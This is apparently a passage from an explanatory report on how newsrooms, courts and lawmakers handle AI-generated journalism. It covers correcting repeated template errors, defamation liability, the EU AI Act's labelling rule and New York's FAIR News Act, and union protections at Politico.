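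The Financial Times's rule is easier to apply, but it treats using AI to shorten a draft much like using it to write a whole article. Gigot's test fits the reasons people read opinion pieces, but it works best for famous contributors. An editor who had never met "Margaux Blanchard", the fake freelancer, could not have known whether an argument was hers. Neither test deals with accuracy. Druckenmiller's comparison is weak here because a calculator doesn't change the meaning of a sum, while a model that condenses a draft can restate a fear as a fact. The author is most likely to notice the change, but only if they reread the result closely.

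Newsrooms that ban AI also have to tell their contributors about the ban. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, who had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and improve some phrases. Its editor-in-chief admitted that nobody had sent her the guidelines beforehand. The Saturday Paper, whose publisher also bans AI in its journalism, kept one of her articles online with a note. The Sydney Morning Herald removed a piece by Cath Ellis, an academic who had loaded 40,000 words of her own writing into Copilot, an AI assistant, and built early drafts from its summaries. Ellis said she had written the article "with AI" and that AI had not written it. The Herald's executive editor said AI "cannot be used to write stories for publication".

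### Correcting every copy

Suppose a template about vacant homes produces 250 local stories, and a faulty rule inserts "doubled" for any rise of 50% or more. The number of vacant homes rose that much in 40 areas but doubled in only three, so 37 stories are false. A reader complains about the Northbridge story and an editor corrects it, but the other 36 false stories remain online.

To correct them all, the newsroom should:

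1. Stop the template, so that it produces no more stories with the fault.
2. Find out whether the fault lies in the data, a rule, the software or a later edit.
3. Search for every story that the fault could have affected, and check each one.
4. Correct the stories on its own site and in its apps, newsletters and social media posts.
5. Send the correction to every outlet that received a copy, and check that each has used it.
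6. Tell readers what was wrong, what is right and what caused the error.

The search is quick if the newsroom has stored the data, the template version and the list of recipients with each story. A program can then list all 40 stories that used the "doubled" rule and compare their figures. Without those records, somebody has to search the web for the wording, which local editors may have changed.

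Language models make the search harder, because the same instruction can produce a mistake in one story and not in the next. Someone has to reread everything the tool helped to write, as CNET did with its explainers. The New York Times checked earlier reviews by Alex Preston, the freelancer whose AI tool had copied from The Guardian, and reported no problems in them, but it still stopped working with Preston.

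A newsroom can't correct copies of its story that are published elsewhere. AP could correct its story about Netflix, but the Los Angeles Times and CNBC also had to replace the versions on their own sites. A printed page can't be replaced, so a newspaper has to run the correction in a later issue.

Publishers vary widely in how much they tell readers. The New York Times's note on Poilievre is a good model because it gives both the error and its cause. When Politiken corrected its fact box, it described its AI tests at some length but did not specify which claims about the author had been wrong. When several publications removed articles by the freelancer Victoria Goldiee, The Guardian cited only "editorial standards reasons". The editor of the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland explained that the quotations were probably fabricated and apologised directly to the people misquoted. Readers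 who had relied on those quotations could learn that they were unsafe from the Journal's notice, but not from The Guardian's.

### Defamation

A correction may not be enough for someone a story has falsely accused of a crime. That person can sue for defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. In the United States, a public official or public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A private person usually has to show only that the publisher was careless.

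Software can't know or ignore anything in this sense, so a court would have to consider what the people responsible for it knew and did. If a publisher finds in testing that one in 100 of its crime briefs names the wrong suspect, but still publishes 50 a day without checking them, a private person it wrongly names would have a strong argument that it was careless. The accusation would still be false even if the brief carried a note saying that AI wrote it.

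Blaming the supplier is also a weak defence, because someone who repeats a defamatory statement can generally be liable along with the person who first made it. Courts in some American states protect newspapers that reprint a reputable agency's story without reason to doubt it. It is unclear how far that protection would extend to a vendor's AI-generated text, particularly if the newspaper knew nobody had checked it.

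Courts have decided few relevant cases. Dave Fanning's claim against BNN and Microsoft could have tested whether a company is liable for a story it only passed on, but no judgment seems to have followed. The makers of AI tools also risk liability when their products answer questions directly. In 2024 Meta's AI falsely told users that several New York state legislators had faced allegations of sexual harassment. Two of them then sponsored a bill to make AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

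### The European Union's labelling rule

Defamation law helps people harmed by a story, while the European Union's AI Act covers what publishers must tell their readers. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) confirms. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed other parts of the Act but, according to the law firm Cobalt, not these transparency duties.

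The exception matters more to most newsrooms than the rule. A publisher doesn't need a label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission (2026) explained in guidelines that July how it interprets the exception. By the account of the law firm William Fry, the guidelines set a high bar:

- Reviewers have to examine the substance of the text, which includes checking facts. A superficial, formal or automated check is not enough.
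- The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text.
- The public must be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility.

On this reading, a second AI model that checks the first can't replace a person. An editor who reads a story only for style has probably not done enough either. If editors read one automated story in ten, the other nine would presumably need labels. The condition about later changes covers the common practice of using AI to shorten approved text. Suppose an editor approves the sentence "There are concerns that Mercer Grant's waste has reached two of Northbridge's wells", and an AI tool then cuts the first four words for a phone alert. The alert needs either a fresh review or a label.

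"Public interest" is a broad term in the guidelines. Stephenson Harwood, also a law firm, lists politics, public administration, justice, public health and consumer safety, along with cultural, financial and scientific developments open to public debate. Council reports and crime briefs clearly fall within this list, and many company results probably do, but it is more doubtful that a report of Northbridge Town's 2–1 win does.

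Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For a publisher with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be €30 million. Publishers don't have to add labels to text from before August 2.

Because AI labels tend to lower readers' trust, the exception gives publishers a good reason to check stories properly. It also gives them a reason to exaggerate their checks. Readers can't see whether an editor opened the sources. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television, took part in the working groups on the EU's voluntary code of practice. She told the Reuters Institute that she has doubts about how the exception will work, because it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets" that an AI tool supplies.

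### New York's FAIR News Act

New York could become the first American state to require labels on AI-written news. The state legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026 with support from both parties, as TheWrap reported. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to sign or veto it, and she seems to have done neither by early December. If she signed it on the last day, it would take effect 60 days later, on March 1, 2027.

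The final bill, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), covers news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". Publishers would have to put a conspicuous notice at the top of the page, or a spoken one at the start of a recording. This would apply to anything accessible in New York, including almost every public news website. The bill probably doesn't cover template stories like AP's earnings reports, because it defines generative AI as "self-supervised" models that imitate their input data, and templates don't learn from data.

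The state attorney general could seek a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. If a court counted 50 unlabelled stories as separate offences, the penalties would total $246,000 ($1,000 + 49 × $5,000). The court could also order the publisher to stop the violation, even without proof that anyone was harmed.

The bill has no exception for human review. Its only exemption is for content that is eligible for copyright registration, which under American law depends on how much of the work a person created. The two laws can therefore require different things of the same story:

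| Story | EU rule | New York bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI drafts a council report and nobody reads it | Label | Label |
| AI drafts it, and an editor checks every fact but changes little | No label | Probably a label |
| AI drafts it, and a reporter checks it and rewrites most of it | No label | Probably no label |
| A reporter writes it, AI corrects the grammar and an editor checks the result | No label | No label |

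Hausmann's and Druckenmiller's articles might not have needed a label under either the EU or the New York rules. Their newspapers took editorial responsibility for the articles, though the EU exception would also depend on how thoroughly the editors had reviewed them. In New York, each author could argue that he had contributed enough to hold the copyright.

An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill went much further. It required a person with the power to reject or change AI content to review it before publication. It also barred employers from using AI to replace news workers, and from training AI on their work without notice, consent and a chance to bargain over payment. Legislators removed all of these provisions, so a publisher could comply with the final bill by labelling a story that nobody had checked, and checking it would bring no benefit under the bill.

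### Whether the law should decide

Supporters of the bill argue that newsroom policies are too weak because nobody outside the newsroom can enforce them. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative in *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that newsrooms "can change them at will". AI labels and public AI policies are also rare at American newspapers, which supports this concern.

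Publishers mostly oppose the bill. The New York State Broadcasters Association says it helped form a coalition of nearly every news organisation in the state. It objects that the attorney general could examine any newsroom to find out whether a story needed a label. Politicians a newsroom is investigating could misuse that power. The bill does allow the attorney general to issue subpoenas.

Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects to the bill on constitutional grounds. American courts give governments more freedom to require statements in advertising than in journalism. Rottman argues that forcing a news organisation to announce its use of one technology, and no others, makes it take a side in a public controversy. Rottman also fears that courts could halt publication. The bill lets a court stop a continuing violation, and a publisher could presumably comply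 by adding the label. But a newsroom that believed its story needed no label would have to add one anyway or keep the story off its site while it fought the order.

Other critics focus on the word "substantially", which the bill doesn't define. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, asked whether a little help from a language model would count. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) adds that the copyright exemption would make editors answer an unsettled legal question for every story. It predicts that editors would label everything or stop using AI, and that small newsrooms would suffer most because they can't afford lawyers.

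That prediction is probably too broad. A reporter who uses AI to transcribe an interview and then writes the article has plainly not had AI compose it. Many other stories are harder to classify, such as a press release that AI rewrites and an editor then partly rewrites. The legislature could have reduced this difficulty by copying the EU's exception for reviewed text. The question would then be whether someone checked the story, which newsrooms can document, rather than who wrote it.

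Hochul's record on AI bills is mixed, so it is unclear which way she will go on the FAIR News Act. She signed a law requiring advertisers to label AI-generated performers. On November 20, 2026, she vetoed the separate bill on accuracy warnings, calling it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might raise constitutional problems, according to Campbell. Opponents make a similar complaint about the FAIR News Act, though it applies only to news, while the vetoed bill covered all generative AI systems.

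### What unions have won

Rottman would rather see governments protect collective bargaining, which has produced some of the strictest AI rules in American newsrooms. The best-known test is at Politico, where journalists ratified a contract in 2024. It requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

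The union at Politico filed grievances in August 2024 over two AI tools, one that wrote live summaries of political events and another that wrote reports for subscribers. On November 26, 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract by launching both without notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The arbitrator also wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not match the accuracy and reliability of human work. These accounts come from the winning side, and the ruling binds only the parties to that contract.

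Politico then negotiated with the union for months over a remedy. It agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). This went further than either labelling law, which would have let Politico keep both tools if it added a notice. But the process was slow, and the ruling alone came 15 months after the first grievance, long after the convention and debate that the faulty summaries had covered.

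Few journalists have this protection. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, and another 41% said they would join one if they could. Staff contracts also do little about material from outside the newsroom. Politico's contract could not have stopped a freelancer elsewhere from inventing a reading list, or a syndicator from selling it to newspapers that printed it without reading it.
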